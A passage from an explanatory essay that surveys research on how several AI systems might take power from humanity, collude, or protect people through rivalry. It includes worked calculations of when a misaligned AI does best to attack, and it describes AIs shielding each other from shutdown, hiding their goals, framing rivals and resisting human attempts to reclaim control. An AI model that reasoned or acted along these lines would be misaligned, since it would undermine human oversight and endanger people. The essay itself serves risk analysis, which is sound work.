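The researchers do not know why the models did this, but they suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity" (reported in Fortune, 2026). A model that dislikes harming any agent should also be reluctant to harm humans, while one that favours AIs might side with them in a conflict. To tell the two apart, researchers could put a human in the same position as the threatened AI and compare the results. They could also vary whether the other AI came from the same developer or a competitor, since a coalition of rivals would require models from different companies to cooperate.

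Protecting another AI from shutdown is much less extreme than joining it in an attack, but it could still matter if people relied on AIs as guards. If one defending AI is all that stops an attack, the attackers win if it refuses to act against other AIs, even if it doesn't join them.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests a more deliberate kind of cooperation. It gave twelve language models the chance to use secret tools to collude with another player, and told them plainly that this would be unfair to the others. It described the offer in six ways to see whether the wording affected the models' decisions. This design separates willingness to collude from ability. But the victims are other competitors in the experiment, so accepting the offer doesn't show that a model prefers AIs to people.

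AIs can collude without an explicit offer. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. The algorithms had a simple shared interest and could observe the results of repeated decisions, which are two of the conditions on Drexler's list.

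Trivedi and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings cooperation. Developers usually train an AI on data and tests that do not react to it, but other agents in the real world adapt. The researchers imagine three restaurant-booking AIs that make false reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables end up empty in restaurants that are fully booked. The result is bad for everybody, even though each AI has done its job well.

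This weakens the claim that superintelligences would be sure to find the best deal for themselves, but it doesn't mean they would be safe for people. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements and avoids bad ones. AIs could fail at that and still reach a narrow agreement at people's expense, as the pricing algorithms did.

### If the winners fight each other

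A coalition that overpowers humanity might break up soon afterwards. titotal expects the surviving AIs to fight until one is left. People would not normally regain power as a result, because the AIs would already control the weapons, factories and computers that decide the war.

Suppose two AIs, each with a strength of 60, defeat humans and reduce human strength from 100 to 5. The AIs then fight, and the winner loses half its strength, leaving it with 30, six times as much as humans have. It would have to lose more than nine-tenths of its original strength before humans could defeat it. Even then, the three AIs that stood aside at the start would each have 60 and be much better placed than humans to take over.

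People might regain some influence if the AIs still needed them. Two evenly matched AIs at war could compete for the workers who ran their power stations by promising them rights. But the winner would have less reason to keep its promise after the war, especially if robots could soon do the work.

A war between the AIs could also destroy both, as it does in half of the cases in Gatlen's example. AIs depend on electricity and advanced chips, but people lived without either for thousands of years. Humans might therefore recover if enough of them survived and the war wrecked the industries that AIs need. Relying on this would be unwise, since the same war could kill most people, and no one would be left to recover if the AIs had already exterminated humanity together.

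The possibility of a later war between the AIs helps people more before a joint attack than after it, because fear of betrayal may stop the AIs from joining forces. If they find a way to bind themselves to an agreement, as the AIs do in the race ending of *AI 2027*, they can attack with less fear of each other and may never go to war with each other.

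## How humans could lose power to AIs that act separately

AIs that distrust each other too much to form a coalition could still take power from people. An AI might attack early because it fears a rival, and several AIs with the same fault might turn against people in the same month. Competing companies and states might also hand control to AIs a little at a time until people had none left.

### Attacking before a rival does

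Suppose two AIs could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Sotala argues that each AI therefore has an incentive to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is low.

For example, suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over if it attacks today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 70% chance that its rival will have taken over by then. If it waits, its chance is 30% of 60%, or 18%. Attacking now is therefore slightly better, even though the attack would probably fail.

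Sotala describes "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak, misaligned AIs break free because each reasons that a more capable rival may exist and that waiting would reduce its chances. Sotala suggests that some of these AIs might not be trying to take over the world and might only want enough independence to defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs.

An AI's most dangerous rival may be its own next version. The blogger titotal points out that developers keep replacing their software and adjusting its goals. If the new version wants something slightly different, the old one stands to lose everything it was working for. Early test versions are most at risk because developers are almost certain to replace them.

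### How rivals affect the best time to attack

titotal expects the AIs to fight each other after defeating humanity, and writes an AI's chance of being the final winner as:

Chance of final victory = chance of beating humans ÷ effective number of competitors

The "effective" number of competitors includes the AI itself, and a weak newcomer counts as less than one competitor while a strong one counts as more than one. The chance of beating humans corresponds to the lower bar for takeover. The chance of final victory also depends on beating the other AIs.

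Suppose an AI's chance of beating humans starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%. The effective number of competitors starts at one and grows by 50% each year.

| Years of waiting | Chance of beating humans | Effective competitors | Chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% |
| 6.6 | About 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% |
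| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% |

The best time for an AI to attack is after about 6.6 years. Humans then almost surely lose, but each AI has only about a 7% chance of ruling the world in the end.

If the growth rates are the other way round, the AI does best to attack at once, when its chance of final victory is 1%. After two years, it has a 2.3% chance of beating humans but also has four competitors, so its chance of final victory has fallen to about 0.6%. After six years, that chance is less than 0.2%. titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario, and notes that an AI that improves slowly should attack immediately whether its starting chance is 10% or 0.001%.

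Competition also favours quick plans over reliable ones. Suppose the AI in the table's scenario has another plan that would be ready in three years but have only a 50% chance of beating humans. With about 3.4 competitors by then, its chance of final victory would be 15%, more than twice its chance with the reliable plan. People would also be better off, since they would have an even chance of defeating that attack.

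#### The option of not attacking

titotal's formula compares dates for an attack and leaves out the possibility of never attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* includes that option, in a model with one AI and one human authority. In one of its examples, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period and values each period 1% less than the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down in any period. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units to the AI, while a takeover that costs one unit and always succeeds is worth 98.

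A takeover that might fail is much less attractive to an AI. If failure leaves it with nothing, it needs about a 52% chance of success for attacking to be better than cooperating. With a 7% chance, it would attack only if its risk of being shut down were above about 16% in every period. With a 1% chance, it would never attack, because even one more period of ordinary work would be worth more than attacking.

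Desperate attacks are most plausible from an AI that expects people to replace it very soon, or that gets almost nothing of what it wants under human control, because such an AI has less to lose than one that expects to keep running.

#### Would failed attacks make people safer?

titotal thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that early AIs will be quite dumb, so most early attacks would fail. People would hear of AIs trying to kill their developers, sabotaging newer versions or reporting each other's plots, and could improve their security after each incident. On this view, a slow takeover is unlikely to come as a surprise.

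Sotala is less reassuring, because even attacks that people contain could do catastrophic damage and leave institutions weaker when the next AI attacks.

A failed attack makes people safer from the next one only if what they learn from it outweighs the damage it does. Suppose 20 AIs attack one after another and the first has a 1% chance of success. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, the chance that any of the 20 succeeds is about 2%. If people learn nothing, it is 18%. If each failure instead does enough damage to raise the next attacker's chance by a tenth, it is 44%.

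People might also respond to an AI attack by trusting the wrong systems. titotal imagines an AI that arranges for a competitor to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people. The public then turns against new AI projects but keeps the systems that seem safe, including the one behind the plot. In titotal's example, the plot halves the AI's chance of success but slows the growth in competitors to 1.2-fold a year. If the AI does this after three years, its chance of final victory eventually reaches 2%, twice what it would have had by attacking at the start. If it waits six years, it has too many competitors for the plan to be worthwhile.

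Early attacks by weak AIs are more likely to cause mass harm than a lasting loss of human power. They threaten human rule mainly if there are many attacks, or if people cannot repair the damage from one before the next.

### Why several AIs might turn against people together

AIs that share a flaw can act against humans in the same period without communicating. Competing companies often train their models on similar data with similar methods. If a method teaches one AI to hide its real goals, it may teach others to do the same.

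Suppose each of five AIs has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and any three together could overpower humanity. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least three are misaligned is about 0.9%. If a single shared flaw determines whether all five are misaligned, the chance is 10%. Dung and Mai apply similar reasoning to safety methods, arguing that using several at once works well only if they are unlikely to fail in the same conditions.

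Shared faults can also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that a single malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation can make every agent built on the same model fail at once. The agents all reach the same conclusion with high confidence, which looks to their supervisor like successful cross-checking.

AIs that share a fault might still need a common trigger to act at the same time, such as a war, a large power cut or the announcement of a new test that would expose misaligned models. Each AI could decide independently that this was its best opportunity. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on AI takeover said that almost any outside event might serve as the trigger.

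One AI's attack could also weaken humans enough for another AI to beat them. Suppose humans have a strength of 100 and defeat an AI with a strength of 60, but the fighting reduces their own strength to 50. They then regain 5 a month. A second AI with a strength of 60 could beat them if it attacked one month later, when their strength was 55, but would lose if it attacked after three months, when their strength was 65.

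A longer gap gives people time to rebuild, find out why the first AI turned against them, look for the same fault in other models, and retrain those models or switch them off. But time helps only if people recover faster than the remaining AIs gain strength. If the second AI's strength also increased by 5 a month, humans would never catch up.

### Christiano's account of failure without a war

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how people might lose control even though many of their AIs appear to be working well. He argues that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of crimes that people report without making anyone safer. As AIs get better at hitting such targets, companies may report excellent profits and voters may say they are satisfied while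 the real situation gets worse. People would find this increasingly hard to notice, because they would be relying on the same kinds of measurement to check.

Christiano also worries that training might produce AIs that seek influence. Such an AI would have a good reason to perform well in tests, because doing so would earn it more responsibility. Many of these AIs could end up running important systems without ever communicating with each other. A war or natural disaster might then cause a few of them to fail, which would disrupt the others, until so many had stopped following instructions that people could not recover.

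The researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers might not realise how such a story ends. A news article about it had described people becoming irrelevant without mentioning force. Shulman pointed out that AIs that seek influence would eventually control the armed forces, and people could then no longer fight back even if they were united.

Christiano agreed about the end state but expected people to lose control before AIs had an army that could defeat a united humanity. As he put it, "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". Military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carried it out. If Christiano is right, AIs could take power without being strong enough to beat all human institutions in open battle. They would only have to be running enough of those institutions when people tried to use them.

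In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take work back from AIs. Once they had delegated it to roughly 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce. The AIs could also stop people from taking the work back, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to.

Christiano thought this future less likely than one in which people solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe. Shulman doubted that the halfway stage would last, because people with fairly trustworthy AIs would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the damage, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose everything. But he could imagine a patchwork in which no AI ruled the whole world. AIs might have taken over the United States and China, for example, while humans still controlled Japan's AIs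 and robot army.

### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives competition a larger role. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue regardless of which participants carry out each step. When a group walks to a restaurant, for example, different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others. It may be easier to stop one person from going by persuading the whole group to change its plans than by persuading that person alone.

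In Critch's main example, software companies sell AI tools that can do managers' work. Companies that use them make decisions faster, and the rest begin to fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all of these companies' workers, who retire on generous terms.

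At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and harm to customers is difficult to prove in court. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

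Critch tells the story several times with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version, and banks automate instead of being bypassed in another. Some governments try strict regulation, but their economies fall behind those of countries with looser rules. The result is the same each time, because slower companies and countries keep losing ground to faster ones. Correcting or shutting down one AI would not be enough, because another would take over its role.

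A faster version of this scenario takes about two years. Automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. They give away houses and food, and most people are delighted. In the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a war. By then people can no longer stop them, so humanity has lost even though none of the three has defeated the other two.

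#### Why would an obedient AI let this happen?

Christiano objected that the companies' AIs in Critch's story seemed to be misaligned in the ordinary way. He argued that an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would go on paying them, warn the board that the company was heading for disaster, and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as electricity. Christiano thought competition alone could not explain the outcome, because a company would give up very little by keeping some resources for human purposes.

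Critch answered that the board may already have told the AI to consult it less often. Each meeting keeps the AI's decisions closer to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors might accept faster, less careful decisions because their competitors had done so, while wishing every company would stop. Small errors would also accumulate. If each of a million decisions preserves 99.99% of what people value, almost nothing is left.

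Much depends on how far caution slows a company's growth. Suppose careful and careless companies each start with half the economy. If the careful ones grow by 9% a year and the careless ones by 10%, the careful ones still have 39% of the economy after 50 years. If the careful ones grow by 10% and the careless ones by 30%, the careful ones' share falls to about 3% in 20 years. Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks that ruthless companies could gain a large advantage early on. He considers agreements between competitors the best remedy, since they would let everyone slow down without being overtaken.

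### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from companies to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But they think it matters even more that the systems have never been able to function without human work.

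Companies pay people because they need workers, and those workers influence what companies produce by choosing what to buy. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages and that influence.

States similarly depend on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that treats them badly enough risks a strike, a mutiny or a revolution. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and had an automated police force would need its citizens even less.

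Cultural ideas have always been limited in how harmful they could become, because an idea that destroyed its believers would disappear with them. AIs could keep such an idea going without human believers. They could also test new messages much faster than societies learn to resist them.

People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to everyone who had lost their job. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for income after losing much of their leverage over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

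People might be comfortable in the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even land, energy and food. No AI has to plan either outcome. People could lose control even if each AI followed its instructions correctly, because nobody had instructed the AIs to preserve human influence as a whole.

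This differs from Christiano's story, where many AIs seek influence, and from an attack by desperate AIs. It also makes the usual comparison of strength less informative. For years, people might have enough power to reverse the process but not use it, because each further step towards automation is profitable or convenient.

### Would loyal AIs warn people and represent them?

The main objection is that people whose AIs were loyal to them would not let this happen. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that people could lose their wages and still own the companies. All income would go to the human owners of capital if AIs earned nothing, and governments could heavily tax any wages AIs did earn. AIs could invest on people's behalf, and people with money would still decide what kinds of entertainment and news were worth producing.

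Davidson also doubts that leaders would give up their own power by accident. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose power and would have strong reasons to prevent it. They would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make their agreements easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that, if AIs reliably do what people want, a small elite ending up with nearly all power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it.

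One reply from defenders of Kulveit and colleagues is that few people today control an institution as fully as this argument assumes. A chief executive who refuses to do what makes the company grow may soon be fired, and a prime minister is under similar pressure. Even an honest AI adviser might tell a citizen that only a complete reform of government would help, then decline to assist because its developer had forbidden it to undermine the state.

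Another defender imagines two competing teams of humans and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives its AI the same instruction but adds that humans must stay in charge. If the more powerful team eliminates the other, the winner will probably be the first team, whose humans are no longer in control. A critic asks why both teams could not survive. If they can, as rival companies and countries often do, the more cautious team may lose some influence without losing everything.

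Ownership may also protect fewer people than it seems to. In a podcast interview, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, why people should worry if they owned all the AIs and received the profits. Duvenaud thought it was a great idea to try to set up such protections. But most people own little capital, and shareholders' rights would mean little if AIs ran the courts and police.

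A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* was unsure where the two sides disagree. The paper may be arguing that not everyone would get an AI that represented their interests, or that having one would not be enough. The first claim seems easier to justify. Even if developers knew how to build an AI that was completely loyal to its user, they might prefer to sell one that also served the company.

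Davidson's own attempt to make the case for gradual disempowerment depends on what customers want. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones selling products based on their models, people might choose AIs that flattered them and played down distant risks. Truthful AIs would be available, but most users would take their warnings as an insult or deny that these AIs were more truthful than others. People who gave their AIs more freedom would get ahead of those who did not, and might come to believe that letting AIs pursue their own goals was right.

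This scenario requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power, and Davidson doubts that they would stay that way. Millions of AIs, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would be working on how to make AI trustworthy. They might solve the problem within a few years unless they sabotaged the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary takeover by power-seeking AIs.

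Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. That is an advantage over a sudden attack, but people have to agree that something is wrong before they can use that time. Agreement could be hard to reach in a case like Critch's story, where people are receiving free houses during the process.

Even if Davidson is right and a small elite keeps control, most people would lose their say over the future. That would not be an AI takeover, because the AIs would still be working for the elite.

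## When competition between AIs protects people

An AI trying to overpower humanity must also beat any rival that protects people. The more rivals protect people, the closer this comes to having to beat every rival. Rivals might protect people for three reasons. Some may be aligned, so they want what people want. Others may not care about people but want to stop any competitor from pulling ahead. Others may profit from what people produce and want them to keep producing it.

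### Aligned AIs that contain a rogue minority

Beren Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals. Every society has some people with no conscience, but they rarely take over because the rest of society keeps them in check. Aligned AIs could likewise contain a rogue AI and eventually shut it down, if enough AIs were aligned and attack was not much easier than defence.

In the second version of the worked example, each of the five AIs has a strength of 120. If the other four all defended people, a lone rogue AI would have to beat them as well as humanity.

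How large a rogue minority aligned AIs could contain depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose it takes *k* units of defending strength to stop one unit of attacking strength, and human strength is negligible. The defenders then need at least *k* times the rogues' strength, so they can contain rogues that hold up to 1/(1 + *k*) of all AI strength.

| Defending strength needed per unit of attack | Largest rogue share that defenders can contain |
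|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

If attack and defence are evenly matched, people are safe as long as most AI strength is on their side. But if attack is 99 times as easy as defence, two rogues among a hundred equally strong AIs are enough to overpower the other 98.

Millidge thinks having many AIs also gives people more than one try at getting an AI's goals right. If the first powerful AI can take over the world, its developers must get its goals right on the first attempt. If it can't, better models will probably replace it, and developers can learn from its faults. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without having seen it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well.

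Competition could also reduce the aligned share over time, as faster companies displace more careful ones in Critch's story. Millidge adds that AIs may change their goals as they learn from each other, and that almost any random change would take them further from what people want.

Even an aligned AI may not defend everyone. If one company's AI in the opening example is loyal only to that company, it may do nothing when a rival's AI takes over another country.

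### Misaligned AIs that block the leader

titotal usually assumes that AIs would defeat humanity first and fight each other afterwards. But defeating humanity might give the winner a large lead over the other AIs, or a single weapon might destroy humans and rival AIs together. Every other AI would then have an urgent reason to stop the attacker, and might help people do so. The AIs would do the same to the next one that came close to winning. titotal calls this the "crabs in a bucket" scenario, after the idea that crabs pull back any crab that tries to climb out.

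This protection can work even if no AI is aligned. Suppose one of the five AIs with a strength of 120 defeats humans and captures weapons, factories and computers that add 80 to its strength. It then has a strength of 200 and can beat any single rival. Each of the other four therefore has a selfish reason to prevent this by defending people.

This reason to protect people disappears if the AIs share what they capture. If all five divided the 80 equally, each would have 136 and none would have gained on the others. The reason is also weaker if one AI gains influence over people so gradually that its rivals never think it is close to winning.

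Rivals may also leave defense to each other. In this example, one defender is enough to stop a lone attacker, but defending is a burden, so each of the four would prefer that another do it. If each independently has a 50% chance of stepping in, the chance that none does is about 6%. That rises to about 41% if each has a 20% chance.

titotal thinks people could take advantage of these rivalries. If people attacked one AI or a small group, the others would be glad. But the AIs would unite against any plan that threatened all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid. People would therefore keep some freedom to act against individual AIs while losing the ability to get rid of AIs altogether.

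### Competition for what people produce

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers AIs that don't care about people but want something people make, such as an AI that needs zinc for paperclips in a world where humans own the zinc. The AI is too strong for any government to punish. Equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. Each AI can take what it likes from the people in its own area but cannot rob the other AIs.

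In each period, which could be a year, the local AI chooses how to treat people, and they respond:

- *Stealing* means taking so much that people would be better off elsewhere.
- *Skimming* means taking less, so that people have no reason to leave.
- *Fleeing* means moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The rival also takes zinc, but not as much as the thief did.

The AI could also buy the zinc, but in this version of the model it never does, because taking it is more profitable. Thompson assumes that theft victims leave and never return.

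#### When skimming is better than stealing

Let *S* be what the AI gains in the period when it steals, *T* what it gains in each period of skimming, and *s* what it gains in each period after people have fled. *S* is larger than *T*, which is larger than *s*. The AI's discount factor, *δ*, measures its patience. If *δ* is 0.75, a gain in the next period is worth three-quarters as much to the AI as the same gain now.

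An AI that skims for ever receives *T* in every period, which is worth:

*T* / (1 − *δ*)

An AI that steals receives *S* once and *s* in every later period:

*S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

Skimming is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging gives:

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up now by not stealing, and the bottom is how far its income falls after a theft. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 20, the threshold is 60/80, or 0.75.

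| Discount factor | Value of skimming | Value of stealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80 | 120 | Stealing |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 | Equally good |
| 0.90 | 400 | 280 | Skimming |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. It has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

An AI with no enemies may be patient enough not to steal from the people it rules, but an AI has less reason to be patient if a rival might conquer it or its developer might replace it. Suppose an AI would have a discount factor of 0.95 if it were sure to survive, but has a 30% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is low enough that it steals. So although rivals give people somewhere to flee, they can also make the current ruler more likely to steal from them.

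Some safety researchers propose building AIs that care only about the near future, since they would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI has more reason to steal. The warning applies only if the AI becomes strong enough to rob people at will, which the proposal is meant to prevent.

#### What competition adds

Thompson derives the same condition for a single AI that rules everyone. People cannot flee from it, but after a theft they have little reason to produce more than it will leave them, so its income still falls. If the AI is patient enough, it taxes people moderately instead of taking everything, so its restraint does not depend on competition.

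Competition between AIs helps people if the AI ruling them is impatient. A single ruler would keep taking everything they produce beyond what they need to survive, but if rivals rule nearby, people can move to an area where the ruler takes less.

Competition can also change the numbers in the condition. Thompson does not compare them, but a few invented cases show the effect.

| Situation | *S* | *T* | *s* | Patience needed |
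|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.75 |
| One ruler, and people who cannot leave still produce a fair amount after a theft | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| People can take nearly all their production with them | 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Rivals offer better terms, so the AI has to skim less | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Easy movement and better terms | 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 |

Being able to leave easily protects people because an AI that steals from them loses more of its future income. Better offers from rivals benefit people while they last, but also make skimming less profitable and theft more tempting. Competition protects people most when they can leave quickly and take their skills and equipment with them.

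An AI that lives off people also has a reason to keep other AIs away from them, much as a farmer guards a flock. Rivals would have to defeat the guarding AI before they could rob people, but those people have already lost power to the AI that guards them.

#### Would people have anything to offer?

The model assumes that human output remains valuable. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every job can gain by leaving some of them to others. A superintelligence might mine zinc more efficiently than humans, but if it can use the same computing power to design spacecraft, it may prefer to leave the mining to people.

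But people take up land and use energy. If people on a piece of land produce 40 units of zinc a year for an AI, and machines on the same land would produce 150, the AI gains more by removing the people. It then has no future income from people to protect, so the condition for skimming no longer holds.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, but they would have to own something it values, which is doubtful if it is self-sufficient, and be able to make it keep the bargain.

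#### Could people leave?

An AI strong enough to take whatever it wants could probably also close its borders. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop its people from leaving for the West, and a superintelligence could watch everyone far more closely. People who do leave can't take mines or farmland with them. Leaving also helps only if a rival lets them in and treats them better, which Thompson suggests might happen if the rival needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

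The AIs must not collude either. If they agree to send refugees back, people are in the same position as under a single ruler.

#### Payment in advance

An AI might also have only one chance to rob people, perhaps because many AIs have an insecure hold on the same territory. It would then lose no future income by taking everything, so it would have no reason to skim.

Thompson argues that people could still protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. An AI that wanted more would have to pay them before they made it. Suppose the AI wants zinc that is worth 50 to it after it has paid, and it would gain 40 by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the delay is at least 40/50, or 0.8. Otherwise it leaves them alone and they remain poor.

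This version of the model has only one AI. If there were several, a second one could steal the zinc that people had made for the first. Knowing this, the first AI might refuse to pay unless it could guard the people until they delivered it.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Thompson's AIs mostly take what they want. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to make peaceful trade more attractive to AIs before they are strong enough to do so. Governments would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their own interests.

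Under current law, an AI company owns its AIs and can delete or retrain any that do not serve its purposes. An AI with different goals therefore has reason to attack people before they shut it down, and people have reason to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
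| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 : 3,000 | 0 : 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000 : 0 | 1,000 : 1,000 |

As in titotal's example of two AIs, both sides attack, and each gets only 1,000. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. A simple right not to be shut down would not solve it either. People would give something up and get little in return, so AIs might expect them to withdraw the right later.

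Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Both sides now prefer peace if they expect the other to keep it. War remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too.

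Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994 from one trade to the next. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today. With one trade a year, it would have to value that gain at 99.94%.

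#### Trade when there are many AIs

The model also treats all AIs as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic at first, because the first human-level AI might run as millions of copies with the same goals and discourage investment in other AIs.

If ten AIs each did a tenth of the trade with people, attacking people would be more tempting for each of them than for a single AI that did all of it, because the attacker would give up only its own tenth but might seize everything people owned. But the other nine would lose their trade with people, so they would have a reason to defend them. That reason would be weaker if less of their business was with people. An AI that earned 3 a day from humans and 300 from other AIs might not risk a war over the 3.

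#### Do deals last only while power is balanced?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise a general objection to relying on deals with AIs. Agreements between people usually work because neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI that wants to preserve itself would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. Predators and prey can coexist because the predator needs the prey, but Bengio and colleagues think AIs may be more like an invasive species, since companies are designing them to do what people now do.

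Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that could defeat people might gain more by trading with them, because war uses up resources and destroys what the AI could have bought. They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But those investors could not have taken the companies by force, so the trial is weak evidence of what a much stronger trading partner would do.

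The disagreement depends largely on what is scarce for the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots would take computing power away from finding primes. People don't need advanced AI chips to live, so both sides gain. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for the resource it most wants. Someone who does work worth 100 to the AI but uses energy worth 120 leaves it worse off.

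They accept that their proposal has no effect on an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. It is meant for AIs that might win a war but would risk a lot by starting one. An AI able to defeat humanity could still be in this position if winning would bring heavy losses or human work was still useful.

Rights could also make AIs more dangerous, because an AI that can own property can become rich and buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They also advise against giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. Enforcing these rules would become harder as AIs grow stronger.

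### Weapons that favour attack

Even many friendly AIs might be unable to protect people from one hostile AI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that secretly prepares a lethal, highly contagious virus and releases it. Friendly superintelligences might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, manufacturing and delivering it to everyone could take months or years. Many people might die in that time, and the attacker could release more viruses.

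Adding defenders does little to shorten this delay. Suppose one friendly AI needs 10 days to design a vaccine and ten can do it in one, while trials and production take 200 days in either case. Having ten times as many defenders reduces the total from 210 days to 201. Preparing before an attack could help much more. Friendly AIs could look for suspicious laboratory orders, and governments could build spare vaccine factories and stockpile protective equipment.

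A virus of this kind might kill most people without giving the attacker control. Friendly AIs would be immune to it and could still defend data centres, power stations and the survivors. Weapons that favour attack therefore threaten people's lives even if there are enough aligned AIs to prevent a takeover. Selfish rivals also offer less protection against such weapons, because a rival that cares only about its own position has no reason to stop a disease that leaves the balance between AIs unchanged.

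### When AIs fight over people

The rivalry that stops any AI from winning may itself be violent. titotal thinks the loss of life and economic damage could be enormous even if humanity survives. The AIs might fight over data centres and power stations, which people also need.

People are in more danger if they are valuable to one side. Suppose an AI gets much of its income from the 10 million people in its territory. A rival could weaken it by killing those people or destroying their factories, just as countries at war have bombed each other's industrial cities. An AI that was about to lose its territory might do the same to stop the winner from profiting. Salib and Goldstein mention the similar "scorched earth" strategy, in which a retreating army burns its own crops.

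Thompson's condition does not include this danger. People in the model lose zinc whether they stay or flee, but the AIs never fight over them.

### Staying alive without keeping power

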